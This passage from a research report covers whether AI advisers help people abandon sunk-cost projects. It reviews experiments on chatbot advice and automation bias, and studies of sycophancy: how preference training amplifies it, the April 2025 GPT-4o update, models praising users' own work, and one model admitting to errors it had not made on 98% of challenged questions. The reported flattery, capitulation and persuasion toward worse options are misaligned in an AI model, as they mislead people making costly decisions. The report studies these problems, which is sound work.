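The gap is also an imperfect measure of the sunk-cost effect, because the two versions differ in future costs as well as past ones. Suppose a participant thinks the hotel would be worth $100 more to the club than the library. She should choose the hotel if she has paid in full, but the library if she still owes $270. Her choices would add to the gap even though she ignored past spending. BIT could have avoided this by telling both groups that they had paid for the room in full, at a price of $300 in one group and $30 in the other.

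Given how the story describes the library, few participants could have had a good reason to prefer the hotel. But 23% of the control group chose the hotel even when it would cost another $270, and losing a $30 deposit is unlikely to explain most of those choices. Some people may have disliked cancelling a booking, and others may have read carelessly.

Pip may therefore have reduced the gap partly by persuading people that the library was better, whatever their reason for choosing the hotel. In the $30 version, the share choosing the hotel was 29% lower in the Shown group than in the control group, and in the $300 version it was 38% lower. If it had been 29% lower in both, the gap would still have fallen to about 21 points. General persuasion could therefore account for about two-thirds of the reduction, and the other third might have come from past spending influencing people less. The experiment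 is too small to show whether the 29% and 38% really differ.

### Why questions did not help

People in the Reflective group who sent only the ready-made message got questions back and no recommendation, and those who kept talking got more questions. BIT gave Pip example questions, such as "What feels like the most important part of this problem to you?" Someone who hates waste could reply that the most important part is not wasting $300. The examples were general enough to suit any problem, and none prompted people to compare what each room would cost from now on.

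Pip's instructions allowed it to name and explain common decision-making traps. But an explanation may not have helped much, just as a semester's teaching did little to reduce the sunk-cost effect among Arkes and Blumer's economics students.

Another experiment also suggests that information matters more than questions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 American adults a range of decisions, from dividing savings between a safe account and a fund to sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and in some tasks they then talked to a chatbot built on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o before deciding. The standard version of the chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The effect was larger when the chatbot stated more facts and when more of its arguments went against the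 person's leaning. It was unrelated to how many questions the chatbot asked or how long the conversation lasted. These last two results are correlations, since the researchers did not randomly vary the number of questions or facts, and none of the 30 tasks involved sunk costs.

Reflective questions did seem to help with another of BIT's problems. Participants judged whether it was morally acceptable to divert a runaway train so that it killed one person instead of five, and to push a man in front of a train to save five. People usually accept the first and reject the second. Among those who judged the diversion first, the difference between the two answers was smaller in the Reflective group than in the control group. BIT suggests that the questions led people to notice how similar the cases were. In the hotel problem, each participant saw only one price, so they had no second answer to compare.

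None of this explains why more people chose the hotel in the Reflective group's $30 version. Answering open-ended questions may have tired people and made them fall back on the existing booking. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people make choices in a chatbot conversation. Some first answered simple yes-or-no questions, while others had to keep track of several linked details, such as the pay and ratings of a series of musicians. The harder conversation increased some of the biases the researchers measured, which included a preference for whichever option was already in place. But that conversation was deliberately taxing and unrelated to the choice that followed, so it is only a loose parallel to Pip's questions. Dropout could also explain the result, since a third of the people who started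 in the Reflective group left, and those who stayed may have differed from the control group.

### Better reasoning or just a good recommendation?

Someone who learns from an adviser why past spending is irrelevant should make better choices later without help. BIT tested for this by taking Pip away and asking participants to imagine that they had planned to see a new film alone on a weekday evening, then found that its reviews were very bad. In the scenario, those who had read the $300 version of the hotel story had already bought a non-refundable $20 ticket (£15 in the UK), while those who had read the $30 version had not yet bought one. Everyone rated how likely they were to go, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much".

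The effect of having a ticket did not differ significantly between the four groups, so BIT found no sign that the benefit of Pip's advice had carried over. This fits the idea that people in the Shown group had followed a recommendation without learning a general lesson, but it is not strong evidence. Most of them may have seen only one reply about the hotel, which gave them little to learn from. The cinema question also had the same flaw as the hotel story, because people without a ticket would have to pay $20 to go. They therefore had a good reason to be less keen than people with a ticket, and an adviser shouldn't remove that difference.

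BIT's other questions also suggest that people mostly took their answers from Pip. BIT asked participants how many babies are born in the US each day, after asking whether the number was above or below a figure randomly set at 100 or 50,000. People's estimates usually drift towards such figures. The drift almost vanished in the Shown group, where Pip could supply the correct answer of about 9,900. In the Reflective group, where Pip withheld the answer, the drift was nearly as large as without AI.

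Access to Pip made people less consistent when its recommendation was poor. BIT asked participants to choose a magazine subscription. One version offered online access for $59 or print and online together for $125. The other added a decoy, print alone for $125. The decoy was plainly worse than getting both for the same price, so it gave people no reason to abandon the cheap subscription. Without AI, adding the decoy reduced the share choosing the cheap subscription from 78% to 68%. In the Shown group, which had to consult Pip, the share fell from 85% to 55%, so having to consult Pip roughly tripled the decoy's effect.

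BIT does not know exactly why this happened, but its user testing suggested possible causes. With two options, Pip sometimes treated the $125 price as a trick to influence the buyer, which pushed people towards the cheap subscription. With three options, it correctly explained that the decoy was there to make the $125 bundle look attractive, but then strengthened the bias by recommending the bundle as "the most logical choice", based on the same comparison the decoy was meant to prompt.

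The hotel result therefore depended on Pip recommending the right room. A chatbot can be just as persuasive when it is wrong. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment with two investment funds. The chatbot increased choices of the better fund by more than 20 points when it promoted that fund, and reduced choices of the better fund by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one.

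Someone who follows good advice without understanding it still gets the club a better room. But they are protected from the sunk-cost effect only when they have an adviser and its recommendation is sound.

### The people who dropped out

Many participants who had to use Pip left before the end. In the control group, 94% finished, compared with 83% of the optional group, 70% of the Shown group and 65% of the Reflective group. Waiting for replies made the experiment longer. The median time was almost ten minutes in the last two groups and six in the control group.

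This matters because random assignment makes groups comparable only if the same kinds of people remain in each. According to BIT, finishers were younger on average than those who left, less likely to be employed and more likely to have above-median incomes. Among finishers, 42% of the control group had used a language model before, compared with 47% of the Shown group and 50% of the Reflective group. People new to chatbots may have been more likely to drop out when they had to use one. If so, the Shown result comes disproportionately from people who were comfortable taking a chatbot's advice.

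BIT calculated worst-case bounds, which show how far the choices of the people who left could have changed the result. A simplified version of the calculation starts from the completion rates, which imply that about a quarter of the control group's finishers would have left if they had been in the Shown group. If all of these people chose the hotel after paying $300 and the library after paying $30, the hotel shares among the remaining control finishers would be about 36% at $300 and 30% at $30, a gap of 6 points. Since the Shown group's gap was 16 points, Pip would then have made the sunk-cost effect larger.

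That case is extreme, because it requires everyone who lacks patience with chatbots to choose exactly as the sunk-cost effect predicts, and there is no particular reason to expect that. BIT also repeated the analysis with everyone who answered the hotel question, including those who left later and the fastest 5%, whom the main analysis excludes. Among these 4,412 people, the gap was 27 points in the control group and 14 in the Shown group. (The table is labelled as counting hotel choices, but the figures make sense only as library choices.) The improvement is almost the same size as in the main analysis, so people who left after the hotel question probably don't explain it. But about 700 of the 5,108 people who started never answered that question, so this check cannot cover them.

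### An imaginary choice with an easy answer

The experiment asked people what they would do, so nobody lost money or had to cancel a hotel booking. BIT treats what people say they would do as a likely upper limit on what they would actually do.

Experiments with real money give mixed evidence on whether AI advice still works when the outcome matters. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Neither talking to ChatGPT-5.5 nor talking to another person changed how they split it. But there is no correct amount to give to charity, so an adviser has less to offer than on the hotel question. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks also paid people according to their choices. In the tasks with a correct answer, talking to the standard chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12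 standard deviations. AI advice can therefore change decisions with real consequences, though this improvement was small.

The hotel question was also unusually easy for an adviser. The alternative was free and better, and Pip had all the relevant facts, which the café owner's adviser would lack. Because the library was the right choice in both versions, the experiment could not detect people quitting too early. A third version, in which the library was free but too small for the club, would have shown whether Pip's advice also helped people stay with the hotel when that was right.

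The ready-made message also gave Pip little opportunity to flatter participants, because it asked for help without revealing which room they preferred or how they felt about the $300. People who bring a real project to a chatbot often reveal much more, which creates more opportunity for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of good advice. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the default opening message did state the person's leaning, and the standard chatbot gave 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it. On average, people's choices still moved away from their initial leaning, perhaps because they expected some flattery and discounted it. This shift was smaller when the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive.

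## How far do people follow advice to continue or to stop?

The chatbot in the hotel experiment helped people only because they did what it recommended. How readily people follow advice varies widely. When an adviser gives them a number, they typically move their own estimate about a third of the way towards it. When they consult a chatbot about a reasoning puzzle, they may adopt its answer about 80% of the time even when it is wrong.

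There is much less evidence about advice on failing projects. One set of experiments tested human experts' advice to continue or withdraw. Several experiments from 2026 tested AI advice, but on questions where nobody had already spent anything. Both are indirect evidence about whether AI advisers help people cut their losses. A trial at the University of Stavanger in Norway combines AI advice with a losing project, but it has not yet reported results.

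### Measuring the weight people give to advice

Sniezek and Buckley introduced the standard advice experiment in 1995. A participant makes a judgment alone, such as how far apart two cities are, then sees an adviser's judgment and gives a final one (Treffenstädt, 2017, *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*). Often no adviser is present, and the advice is a number that a computer generated or an earlier participant gave.

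Weight on advice is the share of the distance from the first judgment to the advice that the person moves:

weight on advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely.

Suppose the café owner would have to pay another £15,000 to finish the café and at first expects it to earn £25,000. An adviser expects £9,000, and she lowers her forecast to £20,000. Her weight on the advice is (20,000 − 25,000) / (9,000 − 25,000), or about 0.31.

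That is a typical weight, but it doesn't change her decision, because £20,000 is still more than £15,000. She would have to give the advice a weight above 0.62 for her forecast to fall below £15,000 and make her stop. An owner who first expected £16,000 would stop after giving the same advice a weight of only about 0.14. Two people can therefore give the same advice the same weight and still make opposite decisions. Arkes and Blumer's results suggest that people become more hopeful about projects they have paid for. If so, their forecasts start further above the point at which they would stop, and giving good advice a typical weight may not be enough to make them stop.

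Often the person gives no forecast and simply continues or stops. Researchers then usually count how often the final choice matches the advice. This measure is cruder because it misses people who become much less sure about continuing but continue anyway, and it counts people as following the advice even if they would have made the same choice without it.

### Why people give advice too little weight

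*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from 129 sets of data, covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their answers 32% of the way towards the advice when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. These studies predate ChatGPT, so the percentages may not apply to chatbots.

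If the adviser is as accurate as the participant and their errors are independent, the best weight to put on the advice is 50%, because some of the errors cancel out. If one forecast is £4,000 too high and the other £2,000 too low, the midpoint is only £1,000 too high. People who move a third of the way towards the advice lose part of this benefit. With a better adviser they should move more than halfway, so 48% is probably too little weight for an expert's advice. With a poor adviser, 32% could be about right or too high.

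Researchers have several explanations for why people discount advice. People know the reasons for their own judgment but often see only the adviser's conclusion. They may also wrongly believe their own judgment is better. Or they may start from their first estimate and adjust it too little, but Treffenstädt reports that studies comparing the explanations favour the first two. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur* found that people discount advice when they are confident in their first decision and have little trust in the advice.

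A chatbot usually gives reasons, so people may discount its advice less than they would a bare number. But the café owner knows things she hasn't told the chatbot, such as how reliable her builder is, so it is sometimes reasonable for her to give her own judgment extra weight.

People underuse good advice even when they know how good it is. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) asked 89 people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers that differed in accuracy and confidence. The researchers calculated the best answer possible on each trial with the information available. Participants relied more on better advisers, and advice generally improved their answers. But they still fell well short of this benchmark, even when the researchers told them how accurate they and each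 adviser were. The shortfall was especially large with the better advisers.

Higher stakes may not solve the problem. In *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, Introzzi found that larger financial rewards made people take longer to answer but did not noticeably improve their answers. A more competent adviser helped more.

### When people prefer or distrust algorithms

An influential 2015 paper described "algorithm aversion", in which people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's. A 2019 paper described the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to a human's. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025) links the aversion to a belief that machines should be perfect, so one error looks like proof that the whole system is faulty. According to *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (2026), people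 are less averse to an imperfect algorithm when they have even a little control over it.

Lu and seven co-authors tried to reconcile these findings by combining 163 studies, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*. They found that people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and didn't think the decision needed personal treatment. Otherwise, people preferred humans. By this account, the café owner might welcome an AI forecast of her revenue but prefer a person's advice on whether to leave her husband.

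A survey in *Me vs. the machine* (2025) fits this pattern. Participants rated their preference on ten topics from 0 (AI advice) to 100 (human advice), and the average was 63. They preferred AI only for technology and software, and they preferred humans most strongly for dating and relationships.

However, what people say about AI advice is a poor predictor of whether they will follow it. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025) reports an experiment in which people took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human, but agreed with both equally often.

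In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants rated ChatGPT-5.5 as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than a human adviser (by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each measure). But they gave similar amounts to charity whichever adviser they had.

This may be because ChatGPT and human advisers gave similar advice. When they suggested an amount to donate, the average was £36.70 from ChatGPT and £35.90 from humans. But when the researchers asked ChatGPT directly for its own decision, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. The researchers think it suggested less in conversation because it was accommodating the user's perspective. People may trust such an adviser highly and still not change their minds, because its advice stays close to what they already wanted to do.

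### Accepting a chatbot's answer without checking

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows an automated recommendation without checking it enough. The café owner makes this error if a chatbot tells her to finish and she doesn't check its revenue forecast. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when she never considers closing because her accounting software shows no warning.

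Errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the adviser doesn't flag it, could be especially harmful in failing projects, which tend to continue until somebody questions them. But the recent chatbot experiments gave people explicit answers, so they tested only errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

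In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong.

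Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender". The 80% figure overstates how much the assistant misled people, because its wrong answers were ones that people often reach on their own. The fall of 14 percentage points in accuracy is a better measure, but it includes puzzles on which people never consulted the assistant. If having the assistant didn't affect accuracy on those puzzles, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where people did consult it.

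People with the assistant also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65% for people without it, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

In another experiment, rewards and feedback led people to reject more of the assistant's wrong answers. Participants who earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right rejected 42% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% among participants without rewards or feedback. People deciding whether to abandon a project rarely get feedback this clear. If the café owner closes, for example, she will never find out what the café would have earned.

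AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro's *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could answer or decline to answer questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could ask it for advice. In a later experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, the shares were 35% and 1%.

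In another of their experiments, which offered no rewards for accuracy, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% while raising average confidence from 30 to 76. In the next experiment, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and saw a reminder before every question. They still declined only 8% of questions with access to AI, compared with 41% without it. The money did make them ask for advice less often and answer more accurately.

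These experiments show that people with access to AI are much less likely to say that they don't know, even when there is no penalty for saying so. The researchers picked questions on which AI would fail, so the results don't show how often it misleads people. If the café owner admits that she doesn't know what her revenue will be, she might spend a week counting her rival's customers before paying another £15,000. A confident forecast from a chatbot could lead her to skip that step, whether it favours finishing or stopping.

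People adopt many chatbot answers, although they usually move only a third of the way to an adviser's number. Part of the reason is that an answer a third of the way between 10 cents and 5 cents isn't useful, so people have to choose one or the other. Shaw and Nave's participants could also consult the assistant before forming an answer, whereas people in the standard advice experiment have already given one and might defend it.

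Introzzi's results count against that last explanation. His participants estimated prices with help from Google's Gemini, and they relied on it about equally whether they gave their own estimate first or saw Gemini's from the start. But an estimate made a minute ago is a much weaker commitment than a business someone has spent two years building.

### One chatbot, good and bad advice

Greubel and colleagues measured how good and bad AI advice affected the same financial choice. Their experiment, run in April and May 2026, involved 3,700 people, 2,300 as investors and the rest as advisers or banks. Each investor first decided how much of a fixed income to put into a fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index but charged different fees. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units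 and 3%.

The better provider depended on the size of the payments. Leaving aside investment returns, which affect both providers equally, someone paying in 45 units would keep 39.1 with A, which is (45 − 2) × 0.91, and 37.8 with B. Someone paying in 100 units would keep 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B. B was better from 67 units upward, whatever happened to the index, so the researchers knew the right choice for every investor.

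Some investors got no advice, while others talked to a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini or to another participant. The researchers randomly decided which provider each adviser would promote. They instructed the chatbot to promote that provider and paid human advisers a commission if the investor chose it.

| Source of advice | Chose better provider when adviser promoted it | Chose better provider when adviser promoted the worse one |
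|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider, so the neutral chatbot's bad advice moved the share further than its good advice did.

Bad advice had a larger overall effect than good advice in these figures because it had more people to mislead. About 36% of investors would have chosen wrongly without advice, and good advice corrected the equivalent of about 65% of them. Bad advice misled the equivalent of about 46% of the 64% who would have chosen correctly. Investors were somewhat easier to talk into the right choice than out of it, which is reassuring, but a chatbot that can mislead this many people is still dangerous.

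The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) emphasises that even financially capable people were vulnerable. Among people who made larger payments, who tended to know more about finance, nearly 88% chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did after bad advice from a chatbot. But some of the 88% may have been right by luck. Option B was better for everyone in this group and also had the lower percentage fee, which many investors look at first. People who chose by that fee without doing the calculation might have been easy to mislead.

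Investors who used the bank's chatbot followed it about as closely as investors who used the neutral one, even though they had been told that a participant playing the bank would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. The warning was vague, because they didn't know which choice would earn the bonus. A clearer statement, such as "the bank earns more if you choose A", might have had more effect.

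Both chatbots were more persuasive than ordinary participants. They also appeared somewhat more persuasive than professional advisers, but only 200 investors had professional advisers, and the difference is uncertain. Investors sent about as many messages to the chatbots as to humans, and differences in the types of argument didn't explain the chatbots' advantage. GPT-5 mini rated how persuasive each conversation was, giving the chatbots an average of 6.2 out of 9 and the humans 4.7. But it had also written the chatbots' advice, so it may have favoured its own style.

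Nobody in this experiment had already put money into either fund. The results show that a chatbot can strongly influence a choice between unfamiliar options, but someone who has spent years on a project may be harder to persuade.

### Expert advice on failing projects

Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *The impact of biased information and corresponding meta-information on escalating commitment*, studied people who were already committed to a failing course of action. In their first experiment, people increased their commitment when experts recommended continuing and reduced it when experts recommended withdrawing. Advice can therefore influence people in failing projects in either direction, which is worrying because, as Schultze and Schulz-Hardt note, field data suggest that experts' advice is often biased towards continuing.

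In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that the advice might be biased, and it had less influence. In the third, they made it clear to participants that the experts were trying to manipulate them. Participants relied on the advice less than they otherwise would have, but they could not ignore it completely.

In this experiment a warning reduced the influence of advice, whereas in Greubel and colleagues' experiment it made no measurable difference. People may be less suspicious of a chatbot than of a human expert, or the warning about the bank may have been too vague. The experiments differ in too many other ways to tell. Neither warning made biased advice harmless, so it would be risky to rely on one to protect people from an AI adviser that encourages them to keep spending.

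These experiments are indirect evidence about AI, because the advisers were human experts. A chatbot might have more influence, as it did in the choice between funds, or less, if people think it doesn't understand their project.

### AI advice after $90 million has been spent

Rønning (2026), in *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, registered a trial at the University of Stavanger that comes closer to the situation this report covers. The participants had led other people's work for at least a year. They read about a company that has spent $90 million on an AI language model and finished 90% of it, but a competitor has launched a better and cheaper one. The company can spend another $10 million to finish its model and launch it commercially, or $2 million on a smaller version for its own use, which would save $1–2 million over three years. The case closely resembles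 Arkes and Blumer's story about the radar-proof plane.

Participants first decide what the company should do. They then read advice labelled as coming from an AI. Rønning wrote this advice in advance and made it deliberately misleading. It recommends the full launch, describing it as "the most reasonable choice to protect the invested capital". It compares the remaining $10 million with the $90 million already spent, when the relevant comparison is with what the launch would earn. It also presents stopping as the biased choice, attributing it to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. Participants can then change their decision.

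The trial tests whether earlier good advice makes leaders more likely to follow this bad advice. Before reading about the project, all the leaders work through two other cases. In one, they estimate the value of a warehouse whose seller wants far more than similar buildings have sold for. In the other, they estimate how likely it is that a job candidate who passed an imperfect test is outstanding. A randomly chosen half receive correct AI advice on both cases, and the other half receive none. If the leaders who received good advice then move further towards the launch than the others, that would suggest that an AI adviser's good record makes people more likely to follow its bad advice.

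Rønning acknowledges that practice could also explain that result. The leaders who received the earlier advice would also have practised reading advice and revising their answers, so they might change their answers more readily. The earlier advice also warned them about biases, so fewer of them might choose the launch at first, which would leave more of them able to switch to it.

Because every participant receives the misleading advice, the trial can't compare it with sound advice or with no advice. Leaders' answers before and after reading it will show how many switched to the launch, but not whether advice to stop would have led as many to switch the other way. The company has spent $90 million in every version, so the trial can't measure the sunk-cost effect either.

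The case also leaves some doubt about the right answer. Rønning treats the launch as the worst option and another option, evidently stopping, as the best. The smaller version would at most break even, which supports stopping instead. But the case describes the launch as "loss-making overall", which could mean that it would earn less than the remaining $10 million or less than the full $100 million. If it means the latter, launching could still be right, just as finishing was right for the café expected to earn £25,000. Most readers will probably take stopping to be right because the case describes the launch's prospects as poor. Even so, a leader who chose the launch would not necessarily be reasoning badly.

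Rønning hoped to recruit at least 200 leaders but ended with 102, of whom 53 received the earlier advice and 49 did not. By a rough calculation, the true difference would have to be about 0.55 standard deviations, which is fairly large, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Rønning says that a null result would not show that earlier advice has no effect. Data collection ended on September 1, 2026, and the registry entry, last updated on November 6, gives no results.

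### Does advice to stop meet more resistance?

There are reasons to expect that it does. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) conclude from earlier research that people weigh new evidence in favour of what they already believe. Most people midway through a project presumably believe it is worth continuing, so they would discount advice to stop. They may also be confident in their original decision, and confident people discount advice more. Treffenstädt adds that people with several advisers tend to ignore the advice furthest from their own opinion. If the café owner asks three friends and a chatbot, and only the chatbot tells her to close, she may dismiss its advice because it differs from the rest.

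However, these are reasons to resist any unwelcome advice, so they should also make someone who wants to quit a project resist advice to continue. To show that advice to stop meets extra resistance, an experiment would have to compare people who want to continue but are advised to stop with people who want to stop but are advised to continue, where both groups disagree equally strongly with the advice.

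The available results don't show extra resistance to advice to stop. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt found that people in failing projects responded both to advice to continue and to advice to stop. In the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment, having to consult the chatbot reduced choices of the prepaid hotel at least as much when it had cost $300 as when it had cost $30. This is direct evidence that a larger sunk cost needn't make people reject AI advice to give something up. But participants were giving up an imaginary room for a better one that was free, and they had no career or reputation at stake.

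A better test would give people real projects of their own, some worth finishing and some not, and randomly vary how much they had already spent. An AI adviser would then recommend continuing to some people and stopping to others, with equally strong arguments and equal confidence. If people who had spent more were more resistant to advice to stop than people who had started with the same forecast but spent less, that would be good evidence that sunk costs make such advice harder to accept. No published experiment appears to have done this.

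## What do models say when users show how much they have invested?

A chatbot may avoid advising users to stop a project when they have revealed how much it means to them, for instance by writing "I've spent ten years on this". Such a statement is an investment signal, meaning anything in a message that shows how much money, time, identity or feeling someone has put into a course of action.

Models seem to be more encouraging when users show how much they have invested. They have praised a text more when the user claimed to have written it, and five of six commercial models were more supportive of a rash plan when the user sounded desperate. This evidence is indirect, because it doesn't come from people deciding whether to continue with a failing project. No published experiment appears to have varied how much a user says they have invested while keeping the project's prospects the same.

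### How training on approval can produce flattery

Agreeing with a user is sycophantic only when it makes a model's answer less accurate or its advice worse, so telling the owner of a sound business to keep going isn't sycophantic.

The usual explanation for sycophancy is a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps:

1. A model writes several replies to the same message, and people choose the one they prefer.
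2. The developer trains another model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each reply a score.
3. The developer adjusts the original model so that it writes high-scoring replies more often.

If people prefer replies that agree with the user, the reward model will learn to score those replies higher, and training the language model for higher scores will make them more common.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views had one of the strongest effects, although no feature changed the chance that people would prefer a reply by more than about 6 percentage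 points. People also preferred truthful replies.

Training can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the last step:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose a model encourages the user in 30% of its replies, and people prefer an encouraging reply to a discouraging one 56% of the time. Under the standard statistical model of such choices, encouraging replies score about 0.24 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 56/44. If all replies of the same kind score the same, training raises the share of encouraging replies from 30% to 35% with β = 1 and to 59% with β = 5.

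The same process reduces sycophancy when people prefer to be corrected. Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

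For most of these factual questions, the reward models favoured the truth. They may do so less often for advice about a struggling business, because a rater can't look up whether the business is worth another year. Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that training produces more sycophancy when people rate replies to their own messages, since these raters believe whatever mistakes their messages contain.

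### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's own account, reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model received with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

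The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

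Before OpenAI launched the update, expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead based on the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests.

Thumbs-up ratings come from the people who wrote the messages, so the episode fits the suspicion Shapira and colleagues raised, but it can't confirm that suspicion because OpenAI made several changes at once. Users also rate advice long before anyone knows whether it was good. The café owner could give "keep going" a thumbs-up within seconds and find out a year later that finishing was a mistake.

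### Four ways to answer an invested user

An investment signal may trigger sycophancy because it suggests which answer the user hopes for. Someone who mentions the money they have spent probably doesn't want to hear that it is lost. Such hints can have a strong effect. *The Price of Agreement* (2026), which tested AI agents on financial tasks, found that implied personal preferences caused much more sycophancy than open contradiction did.

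As an illustration, and not as data, imagine that the owner of a guitar workshop sends a chatbot one of these messages:

- "Keeping my guitar workshop open until I retire next year will cost £20,000 and bring in £12,000. I can end the lease now for free. Should I stay open?"
- The same message, with "I've spent £60,000 of my savings on it" added.
- The same message, with "This is my life's work" added.

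Closing is better by £8,000 in all three cases in purely financial terms. The chatbot could respond to the £60,000 in four ways, and one reply could combine several.

| Response | Made-up example |
|---|---|
| Comfort without endorsement | "It must be painful to think about closing after putting so much into it." |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | "Here are five ways to make sure your £60,000 doesn't go to waste." |
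| Endorsement of continuing | "You've come too far to close now." |
| Forward-looking comparison | "The £60,000 is gone whatever you do. Staying open would cost you another £8,000." |

A good reply might both comfort the user and make the forward-looking comparison. Accepting the user's framing is easier to overlook than endorsement, because the chatbot never recommends staying open. It just helps the user try to rescue the £60,000 and doesn't mention closing. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a set of measures of sycophancy in personal advice, gives the example of a user who asks how to become more fearless after a car nearly hit them. A reply that only offers tips accepts the framing, whereas a better one might point out that fear is reasonable and protects people.

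The added sentences can also contain information the adviser should use. If the £60,000 was most of the owner's savings, he may be unable to afford another loss. If the workshop is his life's work, he might gladly pay £8,000 for a last year there, and staying open would then be the right choice. A model that answers the "life's work" message differently is therefore not necessarily flattering him, but it should ask what the year is worth to him instead of assuming it is worth any price.

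### Work that the user wrote or loves

The simplest tests compare a model's feedback on a text with and without a sentence about the user's connection to it. Sharma and colleagues asked five models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. They then repeated the requests with an added sentence in which the user said they had written the text, had not written it, really liked it or disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether each new comment was more positive than the original.

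The models were often more positive about the same text when users said they had written it or liked it, and more negative when users said they disliked it. The models also backed down on factual questions when users challenged their answers. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions.

Saying "I wrote this" signals investment, since writing takes effort and people identify with their work. But the user never said how long the poem had taken, so the experiment can't show whether a larger investment earns more praise. It also measured how positive the comments were, not whether the models recommended carrying on. Warmer comments on a beginner's poem may do no harm, but they could mislead someone deciding whether to spend another year on a novel. All five models are also very old now.

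### Reversing a recommendation under pressure

An invested user may also argue with advice they don't like. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (Cohen and Hage-Youssef, 2026) tested how well two small recent models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, stuck to their own judgment. The models had to price an organic cotton T-shirt that cost $12 to make and would compete with shirts selling for $40 to $95. On their own, Claude recommended an average of $64 and GPT $57.

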